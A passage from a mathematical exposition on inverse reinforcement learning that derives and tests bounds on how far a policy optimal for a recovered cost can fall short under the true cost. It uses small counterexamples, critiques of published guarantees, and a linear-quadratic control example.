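The weights can't grow too quickly along the agent's path. If the expected weight after one step is at most κ times the current weight, and γκ is below 1, the factor 1/(1 − γ) in the bound becomes 1/(1 − γκ). In the warehouse, γ is 0.75 and κ is 1.07, so the factor rises from 4 to about 5.

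### When the recovered cost also misprices actions

For general costs, π̂ need not be greedy for V*_ĉ in the true problem, because ĉ may assign the wrong cost to the action itself. Let 2δ be the largest spread of ĉ − c over the actions in any one state. If ĉ is 0.3 too high for one action and 0.1 too low for another, the spread in that state is 0.4. An error that is the same for every action in a state does not affect the spread.

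The proof changes in one place. Since π̂ takes b,

ĉ(s, b) + γE_b[V*_ĉ(s′)] ≤ ĉ(s, a) + γE_a[V*_ĉ(s′)].

Replacing the value functions adds at most 2γε, as before. Replacing ĉ by c adds at most 2δ, because only the difference between the errors for a and b matters. So the excess cost of b is at most 2γε + 2δ, and

V^π̂_c(s) − V*_c(s) ≤ (2γε + 2δ)/(1 − γ).

Singh and Yee have a corollary of the same form, with δ replaced by α, the largest error in any single cost. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots, 2020) proves a version for costs that also allows for errors in the transition law, for use with robots that replan at every step with an imperfect simulator. When the simulator's transitions are exact, this bound reduces to Singh and Yee's.

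The one-state example shows what the extra term does. The true costs are 1 for a and 2 for b. Suppose the recovered costs are 1.01 for a and 1 for b, so that both optimal values are 10 and ε = 0. The induced policy always takes b, and its true loss is 10. The errors in the recovered costs are 0.01 and −1, a spread of 1.01, so the bound is 10.1. This is only 0.1 above the true loss, and all of the bound comes from δ.

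An experimenter who can bound the cost error α may not need to compare optimal values. Under any policy, changing each cost by at most α changes the discounted total by at most α/(1 − γ). A policy that is optimal for ĉ therefore loses at most 2α/(1 − γ) under c. The bounds of Bozkurt and colleagues give the same result when the transition law is exact and all states have equal weight. A bound derived from the optimal values can be much looser. A cost error of α guarantees only that ε is at most α/(1 − γ), and putting that into the state-only bound gives 2γα/(1 − γ)². With α = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the direct bound is 0.2 and the bound from optimal values is 1.8.

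All of these bounds assume that π̂ is exactly optimal for ĉ, but numerical solvers usually return a policy that is only approximately optimal. If the solver's action is worse than the best one by at most ξ under ĉ and V*_ĉ, its excess cost can rise by up to ξ, and the loss by up to ξ/(1 − γ). The lecture notes add the same term to Singh and Yee's bound.

### When the induced policy is exactly optimal

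If every suboptimal action, in every state, has a true excess cost greater than 2γε + 2δ, then the bound on excess cost implies that π̂ takes none of them, so its true loss is zero.

In the two-state environment, both suboptimal actions have an excess cost of 0.9. For state-only recovered costs δ is zero, so the policy is optimal whenever 1.8ε is below 0.9, or ε is below 0.5. At ε = 0.5 all the actions are tied under the constant cost, and at slightly larger ε the worst policy is the only optimal one under the cost with 0.049 in L. At ε = 0.4 the actual loss is zero, while the Singh and Yee bound is 7.2.

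This might be the most useful condition for a small environment, since the experimenter can compute every excess cost under c and find the smallest positive one. But one state with two nearly equal actions is enough to break it, even though choosing the slightly worse action there does little harm. The policy is then not guaranteed to be exactly optimal, but it can make mistakes only in states with such nearly equal actions.

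### Recovered costs that never understate

Another condition needs no comparison between actions. As the loss identity showed, the true loss is V*_ĉ − V*_c plus the discounted amount by which ĉ understates the true cost of π̂'s actions. If ĉ(s, a) is at least c(s, a) for every state and action, the second part can't be positive, and so

V^π̂_c(s) − V*_c(s) ≤ V*_ĉ(s) − V*_c(s).

A value gap of 0.1 now guarantees a loss of at most 0.1, whereas the state-only bound at γ = 0.9 would allow a loss of up to 1.8. If the optimal values agree exactly in the starting state, the policy is optimal from that state, even if the values differ in other states.

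This bound can also be exact. In the one-state environment, suppose the recovered costs are 2.01 for a and 2 for b, and the true costs are 1 and 2, so neither recovered cost is below the true one. The optimal value is 20 under the recovered costs and 10 under the true costs, and the induced policy, "always b", loses this difference of 10. The swapped costs from the original counterexample fail the condition because they assign b a cost of 1 when its true cost is 2.

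Adding a constant h to ĉ to meet the condition raises V*_ĉ by h/(1 − γ), which reintroduces the factor that the condition was supposed to remove. The condition helps only when ĉ is already high for the right actions, for example because an algorithm deliberately overestimates the cost of actions it has little data on. The condition is also stronger than necessary, because understating the cost of an action that π̂ never takes does not affect the loss.

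### Comparing more than the optimal values

An experimenter who can compute V*_ĉ can usually compute other things as well. The optimal Q function is the obvious candidate, since two costs with the same optimal Q function are identical. If the two Q functions differ by at most η for every state and action, then

Q*_c(s, b) ≤ Q*_ĉ(s, b) + η ≤ Q*_ĉ(s, a) + η ≤ Q*_c(s, a) + 2η.

The excess cost of b is therefore at most 2η, and the loss is at most 2η/(1 − γ), which is Singh and Yee's second corollary. This bound holds however costs depend on actions.

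Comparing excess costs gives a slightly better bound. The action that π̂ takes has zero excess cost under ĉ. If excess costs under ĉ and the true cost differ by at most η, that action's true excess cost is at most η, so the loss is at most η/(1 − γ). Potential shaping does not affect this comparison either, but a change of scale does.

A third option is to compare the values of individual policies. If V^π_c and V^π_ĉ agree for every policy π, the costs must be equal. Agreement on one policy per action is enough, namely the policy that always takes that action. If π always takes action a, then c(s, a) = V^π_c(s) − γE[V^π_c(s′)], so the values of these policies determine the cost of every action in every state.

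For near-optimality, two policies will do: the induced policy π̂ and a policy π* that is optimal for c. If each of them has nearly the same value under both costs, to within ε, then

V^π̂_c ≤ V^π̂_ĉ + ε ≤ V^π*_ĉ + ε ≤ V^π*_c + 2ε.

The first and last steps use the agreement, and the middle one uses the fact that π̂ is optimal for ĉ. The loss is at most 2ε, however close γ is to 1. The original check instead compares V^π̂_ĉ with V^π*_c, which differ in both policy and cost.

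The table shows what each comparison guarantees when the quantities differ by at most 0.01 and γ = 0.9.

| Quantities that differ by at most 0.01 | Extra condition | Bound on the true loss | Value of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal values | ĉ − c depends only on the state | 2γε/(1 − γ) | 0.18 |
| Optimal values | ĉ is never below c | ε | 0.01 |
| Optimal values | None | No bound from ε and γ | — |
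| Costs | None | 2α/(1 − γ) | 0.2 |
| Optimal Q functions | None | 2η/(1 − γ) | 0.2 |
| Excess costs | None | η/(1 − γ) | 0.1 |
| Values of π̂ and of π* | None | 2ε | 0.02 |

An error of 0.01 is much larger relative to the usual size of a cost than to the usual size of a value, so the numbers in the last column aren't a ranking of the methods.

### For which policies must the values agree?

A similar question arises when agents are trained with learned models, which predict rewards and transitions. A learned model usually has too little capacity to predict everything accurately. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) propose that it should accurately predict whatever planning will use. They call a model value equivalent to the environment, for a given set of policies and set of functions of the state, if one step of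 policy evaluation gives the same result in the model as in the environment for every policy and function in those sets. This step takes a function v and returns the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected v of the next state.

Larger sets of policies and functions leave fewer equivalent models, and with all policies and all functions, only the true model remains. As with costs, it is enough to test one policy per action. In experiments on two grid-based tasks and on balancing a pole on a cart, Grimm and colleagues planned with models of limited capacity and then ran the resulting policies in the real environment. Models trained for value equivalence generally did better than models trained to predict transitions as accurately as possible, especially when capacity was tight.

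*Proper Value Equivalence*, a follow-up by Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), is closer to the value check. In it, a model qualifies if each policy in a chosen set has the same value function in the model as in the environment. If the set contains every deterministic policy, any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. Several models may qualify, since a model can be wrong about features that never affect the values, such as the background of an image. When the same test is applied to costs and P is known, only one cost qualifies.

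The set of deterministic policies can't be safely reduced without further information. Grimm and colleagues consider removing a single policy. If that policy is the only optimal one in the environment, the model may undervalue it, and another policy may look better under the model. In the one-state environment, if ĉ reproduces the value of "always b" but not of "always a", then ĉ(b) must be 2 but ĉ(a) could be 3, in which case the agent would choose b and incur a loss of 10.

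This is consistent with the finding that two policies, π̂ and π*, are enough. They are unknown until both problems have been solved, so a modeller who has to choose the set of policies in advance needs all the candidates. An experimenter who has already solved both problems in a test environment can evaluate just π̂ and π*.

### Starting states, averages and discount factors

Apart from the one-sided condition, the guarantees based on optimal values require agreement in every state. Papers often report weaker measures, such as the value at the start or an average over states, and the guarantees then fail even for state-only costs.

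Agreement at the starting state alone does not bound the true loss. Suppose that the agent in the two-state environment always starts in L, and the recovered cost is 0.1 in L and 1 in R. Staying in L for ever costs 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, and moving to R is worse. So V*_ĉ(L) equals the true value of 1, but the induced policy stays in L and loses 9. The optimal values differ only in R, where V*_ĉ is 1.9 instead of 0. Agreement at every state the expert visits is not enough either. An expert that starts in R never leaves it. A recovered cost of 0.9 in R and −0.1 in L gives R the correct optimal value of 0, but its only optimal policy moves to L and stays there, for a loss of 9.

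Averages can hide errors in two ways. Positive and negative errors may cancel, as they do for the constant cost of 0.05, whose optimal values are 0.5 too low in L and 0.5 too high in R. Taking absolute values prevents this, but many states with no error can still dilute the average. Adding 98 states that have no connection to L or R, and where the two costs agree, lowers the average absolute error to 0.01. Mistaking this average for ε would give a bound of 0.18, even though an agent in L can still lose 9.

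*On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2013) distinguishes the distribution over which an algorithm's greedy choices are nearly optimal on average from the distribution over which the analyst wants to know the expected loss. To bound that loss using the average, the analyst has to allow for how much more often the policy visits a state than the average counts it. In the example with 98 extra states, the agent spends all its time in L, which has a weight of 1/100 in the average, so the analyst has to allow for a factor of 100.

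If an analyst computes V*_ĉ with a discount factor γ̂ that differs from the true γ, equal optimal value functions no longer imply equal state-only costs, because the formula for recovering the cost contains the discount factor. The policy is still optimal as long as γ̂ is positive, because it chooses the action with the lowest expected V*_ĉ(s′), and neither discount factor changes which action that is.

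Known action costs remove this protection, because the discount factor determines how much future savings count against an immediate cost. Suppose each move in the two-state environment costs an extra 4, and the analyst knows this. With γ = 0.9, the best plan from L is to move to R and stay there, which costs 1 + 4 = 5, whereas staying in L for ever costs 10. If the analyst instead assumes γ̂ = 0.5 and recovers state costs of 2.5 in L and 0 in R, staying in L for ever costs 2.5/(1 − 0.5) = 5 and moving costs 2.5 + 4 = 6.5. The optimal values are 5 and 0 in both problems, but the induced policy stays in L and has a true loss of 5.

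Even a perfectly recovered cost can produce a bad policy if the agent plans with the wrong discount factor. With the true costs and γ̂ = 0.5, staying in L appears to cost only 2, so the agent again stays and loses 5. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) refers to a 2015 bound by Jiang and colleagues for planning with too low a discount factor. A simple bound follows from the definitions. If costs lie between 0 and 1, lowering the discount factor from γ to γ̂ reduces the value of any policy by at most 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ̂), so the true loss can't exceed that amount. Planning with 0.8 instead of 0.9 could therefore lose up to 5 out of a possible 10, even with the correct cost.

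## What the guarantees of inverse reinforcement learning theory promise

The counterexamples so far did not require the recovered cost ĉ to come from an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm. Such an algorithm fits ĉ to an expert's behaviour, which already excludes some bad costs. If the expert in the one-state environment always takes a, the swapped cost can't fit, because it gives b a strictly lower cost. The theory offers several guarantees about the costs that do fit, but most of them concern how well the expert does under ĉ. The true loss depends on how well the induced policy does under c.

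### The linear program behind the value function

The occupancy measure of a policy gives, for each state and action, the expected discounted number of times the policy takes that action there:

μ^π(s, a) = Σ γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a), summing over t = 0, 1, 2, ….

A policy's total cost is the sum of μ^π(s, a)c(s, a) over all state-action pairs. In the two-state environment, an agent that starts in L, leaves it and stays in R has an occupancy of 1 for leaving L and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 for staying in R. Its total cost is 1 × 1 + 9 × 0 = 1.

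Non-negative numbers μ(s, a) are the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when they balance. In each state, the total occupancy must equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the expected arrivals from other steps. These conditions are linear, and so is the total cost, so finding the best policy is a linear program. Its dual has one variable u(s) for each state:

maximise Σ ν₀(s)u(s), subject to u(s) ≤ c(s, a) + γE[u(s′)] for every s and a,

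where ν₀ is the distribution of starting states. Any u that meets the constraints is a lower bound on V*_c, and V*_c meets them itself, so it solves the dual. It is the only solution if the agent can start in any state. In the two-state environment, the constraint for staying in R gives u(R) ≤ 0, and the constraint for leaving L then gives u(L) ≤ 1. These limits are the optimal values.

The slack in a constraint is c(s, a) − u(s) + γE[u(s′)]. When u = V*_c, the slack is the excess cost. By complementary slackness, μ and u are both optimal exactly when the slack is zero for every state-action pair with positive occupancy.

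In the inverse problem, the analyst knows the expert's occupancy measure μ_E and looks for ĉ and u. Kamoutsi and colleagues prove that the expert is optimal for ĉ exactly when some u makes every slack non-negative and the sum of the slacks, weighted by μ_E(s, a), equal to zero. The costs that meet these conditions form the inverse feasible set. The conditions are jointly linear in ĉ and u, so a solver can find both at once, and they apply even to an expert whose actions depend on the whole history.

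A solution therefore includes a value function, u. At least in the possible starting states, u is V*_ĉ, the optimal value function of the recovered cost, though it could be mistaken for V*_c, the optimal value function of the true cost. The true cost does not appear in the conditions, so checking u against a separately computed V*_ĉ tests the solver but provides no information about V*_c.

The data don't narrow down u, because potential shaping can turn u into any function of the state without changing any slack. An experimenter who wants to compare V*_ĉ with V*_c has to get V*_c from a source other than the data.

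### Costs for which the expert is nearly optimal

With estimated data, the conditions rarely hold exactly. Kamoutsi and colleagues call ĉ ε-inverse feasible if some u satisfies

ĉ(s, a) − u(s) + γE[u(s′)] ≥ −ε for every s and a, and Σ μ_E(s, a)[ĉ(s, a) − u(s) + γE[u(s′)]] ≤ ε.

Their Proposition 3.1 states that this holds exactly when the expert's total cost under ĉ is within (2 − γ)ε/(1 − γ) of the optimum. At γ = 0.9, the allowed gap is 11ε.

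For the forward direction, let U be the average of u over the starting states. Because occupancies balance, the second sum equals the expert's total cost under ĉ minus U, so that cost is at most U + ε. Every policy's occupancies add up to 1/(1 − γ), and no slack is below −ε, so every policy's total cost is at least U − ε/(1 − γ). The expert's total cost therefore exceeds the optimum by at most ε + ε/(1 − γ), the stated amount.

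This is a guarantee about the expert and ĉ. The zero cost satisfies it with ε = 0. The guarantee also depends on the scale of ĉ. If we multiply the swapped cost in the one-state environment by 0.001, the expert who always takes a loses only 0.01 under the scaled cost, so that cost is ε-inverse feasible for an ε of about 0.0009. But the induced policy still always takes b and has a true loss of 10.

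Proposition 3.3 looks closer to what we want, since it concerns π̂. If ĉ is ε-inverse feasible and π̂ is optimal for it, then

inf over c′ of [V^π̂_c′ − V^π_E_c′] ≤ (2 − γ)ε/(1 − γ),

where π_E is the expert's policy, c′ ranges over the inverse feasible set, and the values are averages over starting states.

The problem is that the guarantee takes an infimum over the inverse feasible set, which contains the zero cost. Every policy ties with the expert under that cost, and the bracket can't be negative because the expert is optimal for every c′ in the set. The infimum is therefore exactly zero for every policy, whatever ε is. In the two-state environment, "always stay" satisfies the guarantee despite a true loss of 9. The published proof chooses c′(s, a) = u(s) − γE[u(s′)], which is a trivial cost.

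Kamoutsi and colleagues interpret the proposition as ensuring that the approximate set is not unnecessarily large, since each recovered cost is close in this sense to a possible true cost. However, that possible true cost can be one under which all policies are equally good, so the proposition doesn't limit the set as intended.

Replacing the infimum by a supremum would make the statement far too strong. The inverse feasible set contains every positive multiple of its members. If π̂ does worse than the expert under even one cost in the set, scaling up that cost makes the gap arbitrarily large, so the supremum is infinite.

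### Excluding costs without preferences

To exclude constant costs, Kamoutsi and colleagues add a normalisation constraint that requires the slack to sum to 1 over all states and actions, or to integrate to 1 if they are continuous. When the agent can start in any state, this constraint excludes every trivial cost, because the excess costs under a trivial cost are all zero. The constraint also fixes the scale of the excess costs.

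The normalisation doesn't determine which actions have positive excess cost. Suppose the expert in the two-state environment leaves L and remains in R, and the recovered cost is 1 for leaving L, 0.1 for staying in L, 0 for staying in R and 0.1 for leaving R. The optimal values are 1 in L and 0 in R, exactly as under the true cost. The only positive excess cost is 1, for leaving R, so the normalisation holds. The expert is optimal under the recovered cost, but so is "always stay", because staying in L for ever also costs 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. Under the true cost, "always stay" has a loss of 9 from L.

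This cost fits the expert, satisfies the normalisation and has exactly the right optimal value function, so it passes every test so far. Even combining the value check with full knowledge of the expert therefore doesn't guarantee that every induced policy is near-optimal.

The algorithm builds ĉ and u from chosen basis functions and minimises ε subject to the constraints. In a later result, Kamoutsi and colleagues bound the smallest achievable ε by how closely the basis functions can approximate the true cost and its optimal value function V*_c. This proves that a good solution exists, but the solver may return a different pair (ĉ, u) with an equal or smaller ε.

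### A guarantee for the policy instead of the cost

Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2021), in *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, do obtain a guarantee under the true cost. They assume that it is a weighted average of known costs c₁, c₂, …, with unknown weights, and look for the policy that minimises

max over i of [V^π_cᵢ − V^π_E_cᵢ].

The minimum is never positive, since copying the expert gives zero. The resulting policy is therefore at least as good as the expert under every candidate cost, and so under any weighted average of them, including the true cost.

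Their algorithm treats this as a saddle-point problem, with the learner's occupancy measure on one side and the weights and a value function on the other. At a saddle point, changing one side alone can't improve that side's result. If the expert is optimal, the expert's occupancy measure, the true weights and V*_c form a saddle point. There can be other saddle points, so solving the problem may not recover V*_c.

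In the one-state environment, let c₁ be 0 for a and 1 for b, and let c₂ be the reverse. The true cost is c₁, and the expert always takes a. Weighting c₁ and c₂ equally gives both actions a cost of 0.5, and these weights also form a saddle point with the expert's policy. The policy in this solution is optimal under the true cost. But if an experimenter discards that policy and optimises the recovered cost from scratch, "always b" is among the optimal policies, and its true loss is 10.

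So the guarantee applies to the policy that the algorithm returns. With N iterations and m demonstrations, that policy's true cost will, with high probability, exceed the expert's by at most the sum of a term that shrinks like 1/√N, a term that shrinks like 1/√m, and an error from the approximating functions.

### Distances between sets of costs

Another line of work estimates the whole inverse feasible set before choosing a cost. *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) describes the costs in this set using the earlier split into V and e, where e must be zero for the expert's actions and V can be any function of the state.

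The learner has to estimate both the transition law and the expert's actions. Metelli and colleagues prove that every cost in the true set has a counterpart in the estimated set that differs from it, at each state and action, by at most the sum of two terms. The first is γ times the error in the expected next value of V. The second, e(s, a), appears only where the estimated expert policy wrongly includes a.

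The true and estimated sets are close only if every target cost in each has a close counterpart in the other. If we checked only the costs in the true set, a learner could pass by returning the set of all costs. The Hausdorff distance measures the worst mismatch in each direction and takes the larger of the two. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this distance to analyse the problem, and according to *Reward Compatibility* it gives the first minimax lower bound on the number of samples needed when the learner can query a simulator at any state and action.

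Metelli and colleagues measure how close two costs are by the largest difference between their optimal Q functions. If this difference is at most ε, optimising one cost loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) under the other, as in Singh and Yee's result. When the estimated set of costs is close to the true set, which contains the costs for which the expert is optimal, some estimated cost would give a near-optimal policy under the true cost c, but the analyst doesn't know which one. The cost ĉ that the analyst chose also gives a near-optimal policy under some cost c′ in the true set, though c′ need not be c.

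Even a distance of zero between the two sets doesn't help with this. Both sets then contain the zero cost, and if the analyst chooses it, the nearest cost in the true set is also the zero cost.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, deal with recorded data that leave some actions untried. They first relax the definition of the feasible set so that the expert only has to be optimal from the starting states, and what happens in states it never reaches doesn't matter. Since no amount of recorded data reveals where an untried action leads, they aim for two sets that the true feasible set lies between: the costs that fit the expert under every transition law consistent with the data, and the costs that fit under at least one.

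With high probability, their more cautious algorithm returns an inner set contained in the true set and an outer set that contains it. Any cost from the inner set then makes the expert exactly optimal, even when there is too little data to estimate the true set accurately. This guarantee is stronger than ε-optimality, but it again concerns the expert under ĉ. The inner set also includes the zero cost, which makes the expert optimal under every transition law.

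### Comparing the values of a given policy

Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, compare the values of the same policy under two rewards, in undiscounted tasks of H steps. For a policy π, they take the absolute difference between π's remaining values under the two rewards and average it over the states that π visits at each step. The distance is the largest of these averages, so states that π never visits don't affect it.

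With costs in place of rewards, they prove that a policy π̂ is near-optimal for c under two conditions. The distance must be small for some policy π that is near-optimal for c, and ĉ must never be below c. The distance need not be small for π̂, because the one-sided condition already covers it. Suppose that the distance is at most ε, that π is within ε̄ of optimal for c, and that π̂ is within ε′ of optimal for ĉ. Then, at the starting state,

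V^π̂_c ≤ V^π̂_ĉ ≤ V^π_ĉ + ε′ ≤ V^π_c + ε + ε′ ≤ V*_c + ε + ε′ + ε̄.

The published bound has 2ε̄ in place of ε̄. Without the one-sided condition, the recovered cost of a bad action can be too low. For example, the true costs in the one-state environment could be 1 for a and 2 for b, and the recovered costs 1 for a and 0 for b. The distance for "always a" is then zero, but the induced policy always takes b.

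The expert's policy is a natural choice for π. Zhao and colleagues give an algorithm that raises the estimated cost where data are scarce, by less as observations accumulate, so that ĉ stays above its target with high probability. When the data are full expert trajectories, the algorithm needs at most on the order of H³S²/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states.

The algorithm estimates a rule that turns a pair (V, e) into a cost. The target of an estimated cost is the cost that the true rule produces from the same pair, and the distance between sets is the largest gap between the two over all pairs. If the analyst supplies the pair that belongs to the true cost c, the resulting ĉ is safe to optimise for c, but this pair cannot be determined from the data. Supplying V = 0 and e = 0 gives an estimate of the zero cost, and the guarantee then applies to the zero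 cost.

This distance is at least as demanding as the Hausdorff distance. Zhao and colleagues also show that the measure in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* doesn't properly account for errors in the estimated transitions, so it can be zero for two problems whose distance, taken over all policies, is 1.

### Averaging over the feasible set

An analyst who can't identify the true cost could average over the candidates. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, look for the policy with the smallest average loss over a bounded part of the feasible set. Since a policy's value is linear in the reward, this policy is optimal for the average reward, or centroid.

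Bounding the value and advantage parts of each reward, instead of the reward itself, represents every deterministic policy equally. The value part is as likely to be positive as negative and averages to zero, while every non-expert action gets the same average penalty. In the states a deterministic, optimal expert visits, the rescaled centroid is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for every other action.

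The learner has to estimate this centroid from data. Proposition 5.4 bounds the resulting error by

|V*_ĉ − V*_c̄| ≤ α/(1 − γ),

where c̄ is the centroid expressed as a cost, ĉ its estimate, α the largest error in any entry, and the values are those at the starting state. Lazzati and Metelli introduce it as a bound on the error from optimising the estimate. But its left side is the quantity in the value check, which is zero for the swapped costs in the one-state environment even though the loss is 10.

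As shown earlier, if the entry error is α, optimising ĉ loses at most 2α/(1 − γ) under the other cost. This also holds when the policy has to stay within a budget, as in the proposition, because both policies being compared obey the same budget. The factor of 2 is necessary. If the costs are 1 and 2 and their estimates are 1.51 and 1.5, then α = 0.51 and the optimal values differ by only 5, but the induced policy loses 10. That is within the corrected bound of 10.2 but would exceed the bound without the factor of 2. A small α therefore limits the policy's loss, and a small difference between optimal values is only another consequence of a small α.

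The results above concern the loss under the centroid. For the expert's own reward, Lazzati and Metelli prove that a policy optimal for the exact centroid is also optimal from the starting state if the environment is unchanged and the assumed model of the expert is correct. They also show that, for a deterministic expert, the learner recovers the centroid exactly with probability at least 1 − δ if it has at least log(n_E/δ)/p sufficiently long trajectories, where n_E is the number of states the expert visits and p is the smallest probability of seeing any one of them in a trajectory. With 20 states, p = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 60 trajectories are enough.

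### When optimising the recovered cost copies the expert

The centroid works because it gives a positive excess cost to every action the expert never takes in a given state. Suppose that these excess costs are all at least β > 0 under ĉ. An exactly optimal π̂ takes only actions with zero excess cost, so in each state it takes only actions the expert takes there. If the expert is deterministic, π̂ is the expert's policy. If the expert is optimal for c from every state, the true loss of π̂ is zero.

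Suppose instead that π̂ is only within τ of optimal under ĉ. Its loss under ĉ is the expected discounted sum of its excess costs. Let D be the expected discounted number of non-expert actions π̂ takes. Each has an excess cost of at least β, so βD ≤ τ and D ≤ τ/β.

Now count the same path under c. The expert's actions have no true excess cost, and any other action has at most M, the largest true excess cost in the environment. Therefore

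V^π̂_c(s) − V*_c(s) ≤ MD ≤ Mτ/β.

Only the ratio τ/β matters, so rescaling ĉ changes nothing. The optimal value function of ĉ doesn't appear either.

The bound can be exact. Lazzati and colleagues mention a reward that fits any expert, which is 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for all others. Written as a cost ĉ in the two-state environment, it is 1 for staying in L and for leaving R, and 0 otherwise. Both non-expert actions have an excess cost of 1 under ĉ and a true excess cost of 0.9. "Always stay" costs 10 from L under ĉ, and the optimal cost is 0, so τ = 10. The bound is therefore 0.9 × 10/1 = 9, which equals the policy's true loss.

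The table compares this cost with others that fit the same expert. The true optimal values are 1 in L and 0 in R.

| Recovered cost | V*_ĉ in L | V*_ĉ in R | Smallest excess cost of a non-expert action | Largest true loss of an optimal policy, from L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| All excess cost on leaving R, true values | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 0 for expert actions, 1 for others | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
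| 0 in L, −1 in R | −9 | −10 | 0.9 | 0 |

The argument needs the margin β in every state that π̂ might reach, which is a strong assumption when the expert visits only some of them. If the margin holds only in the states the expert visits, an exactly optimal π̂ that starts in one of them never leaves them. An approximately optimal π̂ might leave them, and nothing limits its mistakes after its first non-expert action. With true costs between 0 and 1, the loss from that action onwards can be as large as 1/(1 − γ), and the bound becomes τ/(β(1 − γ)).

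### Whether the environment allows a margin

When costs may depend on the action, the analyst can always create a margin by assigning higher costs to non-expert actions. When costs depend only on the state, whether a margin is possible depends on the environment. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three cases for state-only rewards. In some environments, only the zero reward makes the expert optimal. In others, some non-zero rewards do too, but always with a tie. In the rest, some reward makes the expert strictly better than every alternative in every state.

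The condition for the last case, β-strict separability, is a margin condition. It requires a reward whose absolute values add up to 1 and for which the expert's action leads to an expected future value at least β higher than any other action does, assuming the agent follows the expert afterwards. For a state-only reward, the excess cost is γ times this difference in expected future value. With the true cost, the two-state environment satisfies the condition for β = 1, and the excess cost is 0.9 × 1, as found before.

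Komanduru and Honorio recover the reward with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that make the difference at least 1 in the estimated environment. The difference is a linear function of the reward whose coefficients depend on the transition law. If each estimated coefficient is within β/2 of its true value, the expert is also optimal for the recovered reward in the real environment.

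At an error of β/2, the theorem guarantees only that the real difference isn't negative, so another action may tie with the expert's. The theorem's more general version rules out such ties when the error is at most β/3. The real difference is then at least 1/2, every non-expert action has an excess cost of at least γ/2, and the bound Mτ/β applies with γ/2 in place of β.

The number of samples needed grows as 1/β², so ties in the real environment would require infinitely many. The constants are also large. With two states, two actions, γ = 0.9, β = 1, a chance of at least 1/2 of reaching each state in one step, and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 27 million samples for the β/2 guarantee. That is surely far more than anyone would need in practice.

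### Demonstrators who are not optimal

The margin argument is weaker when the demonstrator is imperfect, because a policy that copies the demonstrator also copies its mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, from May 2026, uses several imperfect demonstrators. The analyst specifies an upper limit on each demonstrator's loss and keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within its limit. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set of rewards but cannot enlarge it.

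The paper measures success by the largest loss of the truly optimal policy under any reward in the set. It proves that this loss is small if some mixture of the demonstrators has nearly the optimal occupancy measure and a small average declared limit. The loss can also be small when every demonstrator is poor, as long as each reward under which the truly optimal policy has a large loss violates some demonstrator's limit.

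Again, the guarantee is about a policy that is good under ĉ, and a constant reward has a gap of zero. The paper acknowledges that constant rewards remain in the set and proposes ways to avoid them. One is to require a positive slack, or margin, for actions that no demonstrator took. An optimal policy for ĉ then uses only actions that at least one demonstrator took, though it could still combine their mistakes. Another is to choose the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a deliberately weak baseline policy.

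In an experiment on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcuts, each demonstrator knew just one shortcut. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the optimal policy's average loss under the recovered reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method, which treats the demonstrators as noisily following the reward, the loss only fell from 0.564 to 0.550. The improvement is real, but this score can't be used as a measure of the induced policy's true loss, because a constant reward would have scored zero loss. The baseline rule does exclude the constant reward.

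A constant reward does not pass the test in the paper's second experiment. The researchers trained a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score solutions to arithmetic problems, using five demonstrators who each knew how to use only one of five tools. They counted how often the model scored the optimal solution above one with at most one wrong tool call. A constant score would rank the optimal solution higher half the time. Their method averaged 70% and the maximum-entropy method 32%. This test measures whether the recovered preferences rank the right action first, which is closer to what the induced policy depends on.

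## Calculations in linear-quadratic control

In a linear-quadratic problem, states and actions are real numbers or vectors, the next state is a linear function of both, and the cost is quadratic. It is one of the few problems with continuous actions that a person can solve by hand. Even in its simplest version, where the cost has only two unknown numbers, the optimal value function does not determine the policy.

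### One state and one control

Let x be an object's distance from its target. At each step the agent chooses a push u, incurs a cost of Qx² + Ru², and the state becomes x + u. The positive weights Q and R determine how much distance and pushing add to the cost. Costs are not discounted (γ = 1), but the total is finite if the agent brings x to zero quickly enough.

Suppose that the optimal value function has the form px². The Bellman optimality equation is then

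px² = min over u of { Qx² + Ru² + p(x + u)² }.

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −Kx, with K = p/(R + p). The number K is called the gain, and here it is the fraction of the remaining distance that the agent removes at each step. Substituting this u into the equation gives

p = Q + pR/(R + p), or equivalently Q = p²/(R + p) = pK.

This is the Riccati equation for the problem. It has exactly one positive solution p for each pair Q and R.

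### One value function for every gain between 0 and 1

Set p = 1, so that the optimal value function is x². The Riccati equation then gives Q = K, and the formula for the gain gives R = (1 − K)/K. So for every K between 0 and 1, the cost

Kx² + ((1 − K)/K)u²

has the optimal value function x² and the optimal gain K. An agent with a low gain stays away from the target for longer, but being away costs it less per step, and the totals come out equal. In terms of the earlier split of a cost into two parts, the value part is x² for the whole family, while the excess cost, (u + Kx)²/K, is zero at a different push for each K.

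Take the true cost to be Q = 0.5 and R = 1, which gives p = 1 and K = 0.5. Under any gain K, the state after t steps is (1 − K)^t times the starting state. Starting from x = 1, the true total cost is therefore

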